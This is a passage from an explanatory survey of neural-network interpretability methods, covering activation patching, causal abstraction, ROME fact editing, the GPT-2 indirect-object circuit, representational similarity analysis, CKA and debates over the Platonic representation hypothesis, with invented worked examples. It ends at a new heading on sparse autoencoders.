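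To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They compared the continuations "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. They then changed "she" to "he" and patched in the resulting attention weights. In GPT-2 small, patching ten of the 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them, and the first six that their search selected were in two neighbouring middle layers. One of these layers contained a head that attended directly from the pronoun to the stereotypical person. The heads' separate effects nearly summed to their combined effect, unlike those of the neurons.

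A weakness of the profession measure is that part of the total effect reflects ordinary knowledge of English, since "man" takes "he" by definition. A model that gave "he" and "she" equal probabilities after "nurse" would have no bias on this measure, but if *y* still rose to 13.1 for "man", the total effect would be about 12. Some of the neurons the method finds may therefore represent gender in general rather than a stereotype about nurses.

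### Testing for a particular algorithm

An indirect effect is a single number, so researchers can't tell from it what the component contributes to the calculation. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) tested whether a model follows a specific procedure.

Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Flowers are plants, so if the children are holding flowers, they are holding plants. The word "not" reverses the inference, so if the children are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers. A simple algorithm solves every such example by working out how the two differing words are related and reversing the relation if the sentences contain "not".

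If BERT works this way, it must store the relation between the two words somewhere before it deals with "not". Geiger and colleagues looked for that place with what they call an interchange intervention. They ran the model on one example, replaced a single activation vector with the one from another example, and let the model finish. Suppose the first example asks whether "not holding flowers" follows from "not holding plants", and the activation comes from an example that goes from "pugs" to "dogs". The relation between the words is now reversed, so the answer should change from "follows" to "does not follow". If both examples have the same relation, the answer should stay the same.

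After preliminary tests at 36 locations, they chose the third layer above the word that differs in the second sentence. They ran about seven million swaps there, one for every pair of their 2,678 examples. The model behaved exactly as the algorithm predicted within four subsets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If swaps had random effects, even one such subset of more than 20 examples would be extraordinarily unlikely. But the largest subset is less than 4 per cent of the data, which is why the title includes "partially". They searched only one location thoroughly and may have missed larger subsets.

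Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, developed this into a general method with three steps:

1. Write down an algorithm that might explain the model's behaviour. They suggest linguistics and cognitive science as sources of candidates.
2. Match each intermediate value in the algorithm to a location in the network.
3. Swap activations at that location and check that the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

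They illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores the result at some location, then adds the third. For the input (1, 2, 3), it outputs 6. A researcher replaces the activation at that location with the one the network produces for (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the network should add 4 + 5 to the original 3 and output 12. If it outputs something else, the sum of the first two numbers is not stored there, or the network uses another method. When every possible swap gives the predicted result, the hypothesized algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that preserves its cause-and-effect relations.

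Geiger and colleagues' case study used harder examples, with words such as "every", "some" and "no" in both sentences. A BERT model got 88 per cent right and an LSTM 46 per cent. Swaps matched the proposed algorithm on much larger subsets of examples in BERT than in the LSTM. They also trained probes on BERT, which found the relation between the object phrases at nearly every location tested. The swaps showed that BERT used this information in the predicted way at only a few of those locations, which strongly supports the earlier criticism of probes.

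### One patch, step by step

Agreement makes a simple test case because the two inputs can be a minimal pair. The sentences and effect measure below come from *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), but the model and all the probabilities are invented.

The base sentence is "The author near the senators", and the source sentence is "The authors near the senators". Both are grammatical, and both contain "senators", so that word cannot explain any difference between them.

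First, run the model on the base sentence. It gives "is" a probability of 0.40 and "are" 0.05. Next, run it on the source sentence and save every activation. This time "is" gets 0.05 and "are" 0.40. Finally, run the base sentence again, but replace the residual stream at one word and one layer with the saved vector, and let the later layers continue as usual. The measure is

effect = ln [ (*P*(is) / *P*(are)) before the patch × (*P*(are) / *P*(is)) after the patch ]

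If the patch does nothing, the two ratios cancel and the effect is ln 1 = 0. Repeating the last step at different places might give:

| Where the patch goes | *P*(is) | *P*(are) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "author", layer 2 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 4.16 |
| "senators", layer 2 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 |
| "author", layer 10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 |
| "senators", layer 10 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 3.47 |

In the last row, for example, the ratio is 8 before the patch and 4 after it, and ln(8 × 4) is 3.47. At layer 2, the subject's grammatical number is still encoded at the subject, "author". By layer 10, the model has copied it to the last word, where it will predict the verb, and no longer uses the copy at "author". Attention heads between these layers must have moved it, since only attention carries information from one position to another. A researcher would look for those heads next.

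Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) use one formula for patching and ablation in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. It is the difference between the output when a component has its natural value and the output when the component is set to another value. That other value comes from a different input in patching, and is zero or an average in ablation.

### Where does GPT store a fact?

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used patching to look for facts in GPT-2 XL. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model predicts "Seattle". The researchers ran the prompt normally and saved the activations. They then added random noise to the word vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from predicting "Seattle". In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one activation to its saved value. They call this procedure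 causal tracing.

Let *P* be the probability of "Seattle" in the normal run, *P*\* the probability with noise, and *P*\*ᵣ the probability with noise and one restored activation. Then

total effect = *P* − *P*\*

indirect effect = *P*\*ᵣ − *P*\*

Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the best single state in the middle layers, at the last word piece of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the output of a feed-forward network there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. A second peak, at the end of the prompt in the last layers, was expected because the model makes its prediction there.

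From this they proposed that feed-forward networks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject, and that attention later carries them to the end of the sentence. To test the idea, they changed the weights. They treated one table of weights *W* as a memory that turns a "key" vector for the subject into a "value" vector for what the model knows about it. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), finds a key *k* for the Space Needle and a value *v* that makes the model answer "Paris". It then makes the smallest disturbance to other stored associations that satisfies

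*W*new *k* = *v*

On a standard test of 10,000 facts, the model edited with ROME gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time. Overall, ROME did about as well as more complicated editing methods.

Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda reported in 2023 that patching can point to different parts of a model depending on how the researcher corrupts the input. They recommended replacing words with other suitable words, as in a minimal pair, because adding noise, like setting a unit to zero, can give later layers unfamiliar input.

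### Mary, John and 26 attention heads

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to explain a whole behaviour rather than locate one piece of information. They studied how GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such prompts. Its score for the right name was 3.56 higher on average, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as probable.

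The contrast prompts were the same sentences with three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice. This kept the grammar but removed the clue that "John" had already been mentioned.

Patching a head's output affects everything that comes after it, which makes it hard to tell what the head influences directly. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching. They replaced a head's output with its value from the three-name prompt, but only along the direct route to one later component, and kept the other heads as they were. They started at the model's output and worked backwards. Three heads in the last layers had a large positive effect on the answer. These heads attended to "Mary" and copied whatever name they attended to. Wang and colleagues then asked which earlier heads controlled that attention, and repeated the process. The main parts of the circuit do the following:

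| Step | Heads |
|---|---|
| Detect that "John" occurs twice | Duplicate token heads, with help from two other kinds |
| Turn attention away from "John" | S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) |
| Copy the remaining name to the output | Name mover heads |

The full circuit has 26 heads. Some lower the right answer's score, possibly to reduce the penalty for confident mistakes. Others copy the name only when the usual name movers are disabled. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, the score difference fell by only 5 per cent because these backup heads copied the name instead. The team found this compensation before Google DeepMind described the Hydra effect.

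They then tested the circuit against the whole model. With everything outside the 26 heads replaced by averages from the three-name prompts, the model kept 87 per cent of its original score difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did at least as well, so this test alone cannot show that a circuit is complete. A stricter test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the whole model. If the circuit includes everything relevant, the removal should affect both equally. This held for random sets of heads, but Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit failed on some sets found by searching for large differences. For those sets, the results differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original score difference.

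The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds "Mary" by ruling out the repeated name, it should struggle when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the prompt, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4 per cent. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but it is still the kind that Lindsay asked for.

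### Credit for the method

In 2022 Neel Nanda published a popular guide to mechanistic interpretability that attributed activation patching to the ROME paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had already applied the method to neural networks in 2020. The guide also counted patching as mechanistic interpretability but didn't count the ROME paper.

The research papers had the history right. Meng and colleagues name Vig and colleagues as their precedent, and Yonatan Belinkov is an author of both papers. Wang and colleagues describe path patching as a generalisation of Vig and colleagues' approach. A newcomer who relied on the guide would have missed this and placed the method's origin in 2022. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many tutorials begin their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, so such a reader may never have come across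 the earlier work. (The communities' wider dispute over credit belongs to the history of their workshops.)

In an earlier experiment on subject-verb agreement, published in 2018, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust an LSTM's hidden states so that they encoded the subject's correct grammatical number, and the network made fewer agreement errors. Patching also changes activations during a run, but it copies the new values from a run on another sentence.

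### A benchmark from psycholinguistics

By 2024 psycholinguists had large collections of test sentences for language models but seldom looked inside the models, while interpretability researchers tried each new method on a different small dataset. *CausalGym* adapts one of these collections, SyntaxGym, to test interpretability methods. SyntaxGym compares a model's surprisal across matched sentences. Arora and colleagues could not use its items directly, because patching requires two grammatical sentences that lead to different continuations, and many SyntaxGym comparisons include an ungrammatical one. They kept the grammatical versions and recombined their phrases to generate many more pairs. This produced 28 tasks, to which they added one of their own.

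They patched along one direction in the activation space instead of replacing the whole vector. For a direction *a* of length 1, the new activation is

*h*new = *h*base + (*h*source · *a* − *h*base · *a*) *a*

If the base activation is (3, 4), the source activation is (1, 7) and *a* is (1, 0), the result is (1, 4). Only the part along *a* changes. Amnesic probing would delete that part and leave (0, 4).

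The benchmark compares ways of finding the direction. On Pythia-1b, a model with a billion parameters, a random direction had an average effect of 0.03, and the direction from a linear probe had an effect of 3.66. Distributed alignment search (DAS) had the largest effect, 10.74. DAS trains the direction so that the patch produces the desired answer.

That strength is also suspect, because DAS can find directions that make a model give arbitrary answers. Arora and colleagues therefore adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks and adjusted each method's score for how well it did on an arbitrary mapping. After the adjustment, the linear probe scored 4.24 and DAS 3.34 for the same model. The probe also scored higher in every other model they tested with at least 160 million parameters. DAS's larger raw effect therefore came partly from its search method rather than from structure already in the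 model.

Arora and colleagues also studied Pythia-1b over the course of its training and found that the mechanisms for negative polarity items and for linking a question word to its gap appeared in distinct stages rather than gradually.

### Does the place explain the mechanism?

Much of this work assumes that finding where a model processes something explains how the model does it, or at least tells researchers where to intervene. Neuroscientists have made a similar assumption when they treated finding a brain area that responds to faces as an explanation of how people recognise them. ROME seemed to support the assumption, because causal tracing pointed to the middle layers and editing a middle layer worked.

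In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues at the University of North Carolina and Google checked whether the tracing had helped. For each fact, they measured how strongly causal tracing pointed to a given layer and how well an edit to that layer replaced the fact. The two were almost unrelated, and edits often worked well in layers where tracing had shown little effect. They also tried variants of the task, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In one, the tracing results were somewhat related to editing success, but knowing which layer had been edited predicted success much better.

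Tracing may still have correctly identified where a model recalls a fact, since an edit elsewhere might override the recalled fact later. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact, which would explain some of the result. But if edits succeed in many layers, success in one of them is weak evidence that the model originally stored the fact there. Anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour also cannot assume that the traced location is the best one to edit.

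It is also unclear whether ROME changes a fact in the ordinary sense. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that ROME's edits were reliable on the original wording but carried over much less well to synonyms or to the same relation stated in reverse. ROME could also change grammatical agreement. After an edit, GPT-2 XL continued "The authors near the taxi drivers" with the singular "is". Because ROME edits agreement as readily as geographical facts, it may be changing associations between particular words rather than the model's knowledge of the world.

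In 2024, Martina Vilas and colleagues drew on debates in cognitive neuroscience to make a broader objection. They argued that interpretability research often presents incomplete mechanisms. A full mechanistic explanation identifies the parts, what each one does and how their organisation produces the behaviour. By this standard, causal tracing provides a location and a rough function. The indirect object circuit comes much closer, since it has parts, roles and an order of steps. But Wang and colleagues could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. They also left the feed-forward networks largely unexamined, although the model failed the task when they disabled every feed-forward network after the first layer.

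An incomplete description of a mechanism can still be useful, and explanations in biology are rarely complete either. The objection is strongest against papers that treat a list of important components as the final result.

### What can a successful patch establish?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about models into Pearl's three levels, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. The lowest level covers claims that an activation predicts refusal, which a probe can show. The next covers claims that changing the activation changes how often the model refuses, which a patch can show. The highest covers claims about a single case, such as the claim that a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got past its refusals. Evidence from one level does not justify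 a claim at a higher one.

Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. For example, authors wrote of "the circuit" for a task when they had found one set of components that affected it. The figure depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", and Joshi and colleagues treat it as a pilot result about the field's vocabulary, not a count of false findings.

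Their main point about patching is that a component can be sufficient to change the output without being necessary. Suppose two heads each carry the subject's number to the verb, and either is enough. If a researcher corrupts the input and then restores one head, the right answer returns, so that head is sufficient. If the researcher instead leaves the input intact and corrupts one head, the answer stays right because the other head still works, so neither head is necessary. Wang's backup heads show that this problem occurs in real models. When the model needs both heads, corrupting either one spoils the answer, and restoring only one does not repair it. Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda recommended in 2024 that researchers run both kinds of test, and Joshi and colleagues endorse this.

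Joshi and colleagues also describe claims about single cases as largely unverifiable, which seems too strict for claims about units. As Vig and colleagues noted, a researcher can run the same input again under any intervention, so it is easy to check whether disabling a head would have changed a particular answer. Claims about a concept such as honesty are much harder to check, because a patch may change several things at once and the experiment does not show which of them mattered.

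Causal abstraction was meant to support this more ambitious kind of claim, but it has a problem in the step that matches an algorithm's intermediate values to activations. Most researchers restrict the match to linear directions or subspaces, but the theory does not require this. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible match can make any neural network appear to implement any algorithm. They also tested language models with random weights, which cannot do the indirect object task, and found that with a powerful enough non-linear match, every swap gave the result that the algorithm predicted.

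Overly powerful probes had caused the same problem, and intervening does not solve it if a powerful search chooses what to intervene on. Researchers can restrict the search to linear maps, but this assumes that models represent concepts as directions, and it may miss concepts encoded in other ways. They can also run the same search on an untrained network, as in the dead salmon test for probes, to see whether it succeeds there too.

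## Representational similarity analysis: comparing brains, layers and models

Researchers use representational similarity analysis (RSA) to check whether two systems treat the same pairs of items as similar or different. They can compare two separately trained networks this way, or a network and a brain, even though the two systems have no matching units. Copying an activation from one run of a network into another, by contrast, works because a given unit, such as unit 50, is the same unit in both runs. Neuroscientists named RSA in 2008. The idea came from psychology, and a philosopher and a computer scientist had used it on neural networks ten years earlier.

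### Squares, rectangles and persimmons

In *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, Kriegeskorte (2009) doubts that anyone could match brains neuron by neuron, even within one species. He compares fine patterns of activity to fingerprints, which are unique to each person although everyone's fingers do the same job. Different measurements are also hard to match, because voxels and single-neuron recordings do not correspond one to one.

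The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman found a way round this in 1970. They asked people to judge how similar the shapes of US states were, both from the names alone and from outlines, and the two sets of judgements agreed well. Whatever people have in their heads when they think of Colorado, it need not be rectangular. Shepard and Chipman argued that the likeness to look for is between two sets of relations. The internal representation of a square should be closer to that of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. They called this a second-order isomorphism. (A first-order one would be a resemblance between the square and its own representation.)

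In 1998 the cognitive scientist Shimon Edelman proposed a theory of vision in which the brain represents a shape by its similarity to a few reference shapes. Edelman also distinguished several degrees of faithfulness. At minimum, different objects must have different representations. A more faithful representation preserves each object's nearest neighbour, and the most faithful preserves the order of the distances between all pairs of objects.

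In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) turned the idea into a general method for relating brain recordings, behaviour and computer models. They acknowledge the idea's deep roots in psychology, which documents this first borrowing within the study of the mind.

### Four sentences and two models

Suppose that model A has two units and model B has three, and that they produce these invented activations:

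| Sentence | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The cat sleeps | (0.1, 0.2) | (0, 0, 0) |
| The dog sleeps | (0.6, 0.2) | (2, 0, 0) |
| The cars stop | (0.1, 1.4) | (2, 3, 6) |
| The buses stop | (0.6, 1.4) | (0, 3, 6) |

Nobody can subtract a list of three numbers from a list of two. But within each model, a researcher can measure the distance between any two sentences by squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. For "cat" and "cars" in model B, this gives √(2² + 3² + 6²) = 7. All the distances together form the model's representational dissimilarity matrix. Here is the one for model A:

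| | cat | dog | cars | buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| dog | 0.5 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| cars | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| buses | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 |

And for model B:

| | cat | dog | cars | buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 2 | 7 | 6.7 |
| dog | 2 | 0 | 6.7 | 7 |
| cars | 7 | 6.7 | 0 | 2 |
| buses | 6.7 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

Both matrices have the same rows and columns because these represent sentences, not units. Each matrix covers six different pairs of sentences, so the last step is to correlate the six distances from A (0.5, 1.2, 1.3, 1.3, 1.2, 0.5) with the six from B (2, 7, 6.7, 6.7, 7, 2). The correlation is 0.99. It makes no difference that B has an extra unit or that its distances are several times larger.

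Researchers have to choose a measure of distance and a way of comparing the matrices, and these choices can change the result. Many neuroscientists correlate the ranks of the distances rather than the distances themselves. In this example the rank correlation is only 0.5, because the order of the four long distances differs between the models. Real studies use many more items. For instance, 92 pictures give 4,186 pairs.

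### Colour networks

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think*, used this procedure to answer a philosophical objection. Paul Churchland had proposed that a concept's meaning depends on its position in a network's activation space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied that positions in two spaces can be compared only if the spaces have the same dimensions, which two brains or networks will not have. Laakso and Cottrell argued that the dimensions need not match as long as the distances between points do. They also wanted a numerical measure of similarity, because researchers could compare two networks' cluster trees, like those Elman drew, only by eye.

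They trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data were measurements of light at 61 wavelengths, of which they kept 12. To imitate species with different senses, they encoded the samples as decimals, as binary digits, as overlapping bumps of activity, and as serial numbers. They trained five networks on each encoding, each with three hidden units and different random starting weights. They then calculated the distances between samples at the hidden layer and correlated these distances across networks.

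Networks trained on the same encoding always correlated above 0.87. Networks trained on decimals, binary digits or bumps correlated above 0.8 with each other, and the serial-number networks correlated somewhat less with the rest.

The decimal and bump encodings already had almost identical distances before training, so the match between those two networks is weak evidence that the networks learned the same thing. The binary encoding is more informative because its distances correlated at only about 0.6 with those of the decimal and bump encodings. The serial numbers had almost no correlation with the other encodings, but they were not entirely arbitrary because the samples were sorted by colour.

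Kriegeskorte lists Laakso and Cottrell's work among the related approaches. Researchers had therefore compared artificial networks in this way before RSA had a name, and the neuroscientist who did most to spread the method knew about it. (Cottrell was also one of the two researchers who later ran MVPA on a network trained on photographs.)

### Vision networks and language models

One of the first large uses of RSA, by Kriegeskorte and colleagues in 2008, compared how the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing, responded to 92 pictures in humans and monkeys. The matrices matched well, even though the monkey data came from electrodes and the human data from fMRI. In both species, the largest distances separated animate things from inanimate ones. But human IT distinguished human faces better, while monkey IT distinguished monkey and ape faces better.

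None of the computer models they tried explained these matrices well. Kriegeskorte suspected that a model would need explicit training on categories or meanings. In 2014 Seyed-Mahdi Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte compared 37 models with the IT data. The closest match was a deep network trained on more than a million labelled photographs. Models trained without labels did worse. Even the deep network fully explained the data only after the researchers reweighted its features and added some that separated faces and animate things from the rest. The result still encouraged many neuroscientists to treat such networks as models of the visual system.

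Language researchers then took up RSA. In 2018 Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni used it to study pairs of networks that learned to play a guessing game, in which one network sends a symbol and the other uses it to pick out a picture. The two networks' representations of the pictures came to match almost perfectly, but did not reflect what kinds of objects the pictures showed. Two systems' representations can therefore match closely without either system having learned the concepts a person would expect.

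Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, cited the 2008 RSA paper and extended the method to grammar. A parse tree has no activations, so they measured the similarity between two trees by counting the fragments they share. They could then correlate a matrix of tree similarities with a matrix of similarities from a network. Unlike Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, this method compares whole sentences with each other and, in its basic form, needs no training.

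Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox meets blackbox*, compared language models with each other and with brain scans of people reading a story. They also compared each model with itself while varying how much preceding text it received. If a model's similarity matrix changes a lot, its representations depend heavily on context. The team included Willem Zuidema, whose Amsterdam group had introduced diagnostic classifiers. The paper also cites Laakso and Cottrell, so in this case the borrowing from both older lines of work is well documented.

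### Centred kernel alignment

The most popular method related to RSA in machine learning is centred kernel alignment (CKA). *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for comparing layers and networks. Geoffrey Hinton, a co-author, had used a damaged network to model dyslexia in 1991.

To calculate the linear version, first subtract each unit's average from its activations. Then take every pair of examples *i* and *j* and calculate the dot product of their activation vectors, which is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. Call the result *K*ᵢⱼ in one model and *L*ᵢⱼ in the other. Then

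CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ *L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs, including each example paired with itself. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is the cosine of the angle between the two tables of dot products, if one treats each table as a single long vector. For the four sentences above, CKA is 0.98.

RSA usually starts from distances and CKA from dot products, but the two are closely related:

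*d*(*i*, *j*)² = *K*ᵢᵢ + *K*ⱼⱼ − 2*K*ᵢⱼ

Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis*, calls the differences between the methods mostly superficial. Williams says many people think of them as distinct because the two communities that use them seldom cite each other.

Kornblith and colleagues wrote that the neuroscience literature on RSA had inspired them, and they named Edelman, Kriegeskorte, and Laakso and Cottrell among their predecessors, so the borrowing is documented. The formula they used has a longer history in statistics. Machine learning researchers had used a version of it since 2002 for another purpose, and its linear case is equivalent to a coefficient that the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker described in 1951.

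Centered kernel alignment (CKA) was introduced to avoid a flaw in older measures such as canonical correlation analysis. Those measures treat two sets of activations as identical if any invertible linear transformation turns one into the other, even one that stretches some directions enormously. When a layer has at least as many units as there are examples, such a transformation nearly always exists, so the score is uninformative. CKA's score is unaffected only by rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale.

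To test the measures, they trained ten copies of an image-recognition network from different random starting weights. Layer 4 of one copy, for example, ought to be most similar to layer 4 of another. CKA matched layers correctly 99.3 per cent of the time, linear regression 45.4 per cent and the versions of canonical correlation analysis at most 15.1 per cent. The gap was much smaller for transformers, where every measure did reasonably well.

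CKA also revealed a fault in a very deep network. More than half of its layers had representations nearly identical to those of the last layer, which suggested that these layers contributed little. Probes confirmed this, since their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

### Same distances, different features

Researchers who report a high score usually want to conclude that two systems represent the world similarly. This conclusion assumes that systems with the same geometry have the same representations.

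The two invented models show how this can fail. Suppose that model A encodes nothing about animals or vehicles. Its first unit responds only to whether the noun begins with "c", and its second only to whether the noun is plural. Model B responds only to which animal or vehicle the sentence is about, regardless of number. Their matrices correlated at 0.99 because both animals happened to be singular and both vehicles plural. If the sentences become "The cat sleeps", "The dogs sleep", "The car stops" and "The buses stop", the matrices of the same two models correlate at −0.54, and CKA falls to 0.

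Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call the misleading match a mimic effect and the dependence on the chosen items a modulation effect. They demonstrated both in real networks. They trained one network to sort ordinary photographs into ten categories and measured the distances between the categories. They then added a single coloured pixel to every photograph and trained a second network on these images. They placed the pixel according to the photograph's category, choosing positions so that the distances between them closely matched the first network's distances between categories.

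The second network relied entirely on the pixel, classifying perfectly with it and near chance without it. Yet on test images with the pixel, its RSA score with the first network was about as high as the score between two normally trained networks. Without the pixel, or with pixels in unrelated places, the score was much lower.

They repeated the experiment with recordings from macaque IT cortex and a small patch in place of the pixel. A network that used only the patch matched the recordings as well as a network trained on the photographs did.

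Because they had used the monkeys' own data to decide where to put the patches, one could object that no real set of photographs would contain such a coincidence. In their last experiment, they therefore placed pixels by hand according to the categories alone. Pixels for animate things were close together and far from those for inanimate things, and pixels for faces were close to each other. This was enough to match human IT cortex as well as a normally trained network did. Real categories are also nested in this way. Dogs resemble cats more than they resemble aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture, so a system that uses only one of these features could easily resemble a system that uses another.

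These experiments show that a high score on one set of natural images is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. They do not show that confounds produced the published matches between networks and brains, and Dujmović and colleagues leave that possibility open. Confounds are also a problem when decoding from activations, but they are harder to control here, because a confound has to match only the pattern of distances and the experimenter may not know what it is. Dujmović and colleagues recommend testing on more varied stimuli and running controlled experiments that separate the candidate features, as linguists do with minimal pairs.

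Someone who agrees with Edelman can reply that a representation is just a set of similarities, so two systems with the same geometry have the same representation by definition. This is consistent, but it doesn't address the questions most researchers were asking, such as whether the visual system recognises objects by their shape. The modulation effect also remains a problem, because the same two systems would share a representation for one set of pictures but not for another.

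### Scores and behaviour

A similarity score can also change when a model's behaviour barely does. In 2023 MohammadReza Davari and colleagues showed that they could raise or lower a network's CKA score considerably by altering its activations, while its behaviour stayed almost the same. They also explained that CKA is sensitive to outliers because it multiplies dot products, so a few examples with very large activations can outweigh all the others. If two otherwise unrelated models both have enormous activations for the same sentence, their CKA will be close to 1.

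Networks can also differ in ways that RSA and CKA scores do not reflect. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Keller, Kinger and Zucker trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and used an extra training objective to change how the units were organised. The scores did not change significantly, but the networks differed in which inputs influenced their answers, how their units were connected and how well they performed on unfamiliar images.

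CKA has done better in other tests. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) compared eight common measures on vision models and found that linear CKA was among the best at telling trained models from untrained ones. But this distinction is fairly coarse, and a measure that detects it may still miss the smaller differences that matter when comparing two trained models.

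### Do models converge on one representation?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT drew on this kind of comparison to propose that AI models' representations become more alike as the models improve, even when their architectures differ and one learns from images and the other from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after the prisoners in Plato's cave who see only shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are both shadows, and a good enough model of either would recover the same underlying world.

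Huh and colleagues' main measure uses nearest neighbours. For each picture in a captioned set, they found the ten pictures a vision model places closest to it and the ten captions a language model places closest to its caption. The score is the average share of neighbours the two lists have in common. It rose as language models became more capable, but the highest value was about 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They did not claim to know whether this was a strong match with a lot of noise or a weak match.

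Part of the apparent trend may come from the measures. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared each score with what chance would produce. They shuffled the items in one model, so that its activations no longer belonged to the same items as the other model's, and recalculated the score many times. Larger models get higher scores even from shuffled data, partly because their layers are wider. For random, unrelated activations with *p* units in each model and *n* examples, linear CKA is roughly

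*p* / (*p* + *n*)

With 1,000 examples, this gives 0.5 for 1,000 units and 0.9 for 9,000. CKA therefore has a milder form of the flaw that Kornblith and colleagues found in the older measures. Larger models also tend to have more layers, so a researcher who reports the best match among many pairs of layers will get a higher score by chance.

After the correction, the upward trend in CKA largely disappeared, but the trend in shared neighbours remained. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the distances between them. This corresponds roughly to a lower step on Edelman's scale of faithfulness.

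It is not yet clear why the measures disagree. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that they differ in two ways at once. Neighbour overlap measures only which items are in small regions, while CKA covers the whole space and takes the sizes of distances into account. The agreement might be limited to small regions, or it might extend further but only in the order of the distances.

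Another paper, *Back into Plato's Cave*, challenged the neighbour result. It reported that the overlap collapses with much larger sets of test items, and concluded that models share only coarse structure. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute at least part of the collapse to the test. Ten neighbours are the closest 1 per cent of 1,000 items but the closest 0.001 per cent of a million, so keeping the number at ten means that the larger set tests much finer distinctions. Two models could agree that a picture of a spaniel belongs with other spaniels and still disagree about which ten spaniels are nearest.

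*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives stronger evidence against treating a high CKA score as a sign of shared learning. It studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models, but 0.864 between models with random weights, so training had made them less alike by this measure. The paper attributes much of the similarity to the models' shared transformer architecture. Untrained networks had raised a similar problem for probes. The trained models may still have converged, because training could remove one kind of similarity and create another that matters more. But a researcher can't tell from the trained models' score alone whether their similarity comes from architecture or from training.

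Even perfect agreement between models would not show what their representations stand for. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a unit responds to dogs and also to foxes at a distance, it might represent "dog" and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "dog or distant fox" and always be right. Correlations fit both descriptions equally well, even if a second model responds in the same way. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would require examining how models use their representations in tasks.

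## Sparse autoencoders: the sparse coding theory of vision

Many units in real networks respond to things that have nothing in common, which makes them even harder to label than a unit that responds to dogs and distant foxes. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features, each of which ideally represents one concept. Its mathematics comes from a 1996 theory of how the visual cortex encodes natural scenes, which followed decades of recordings from single brain cells.

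### One cell, one concept

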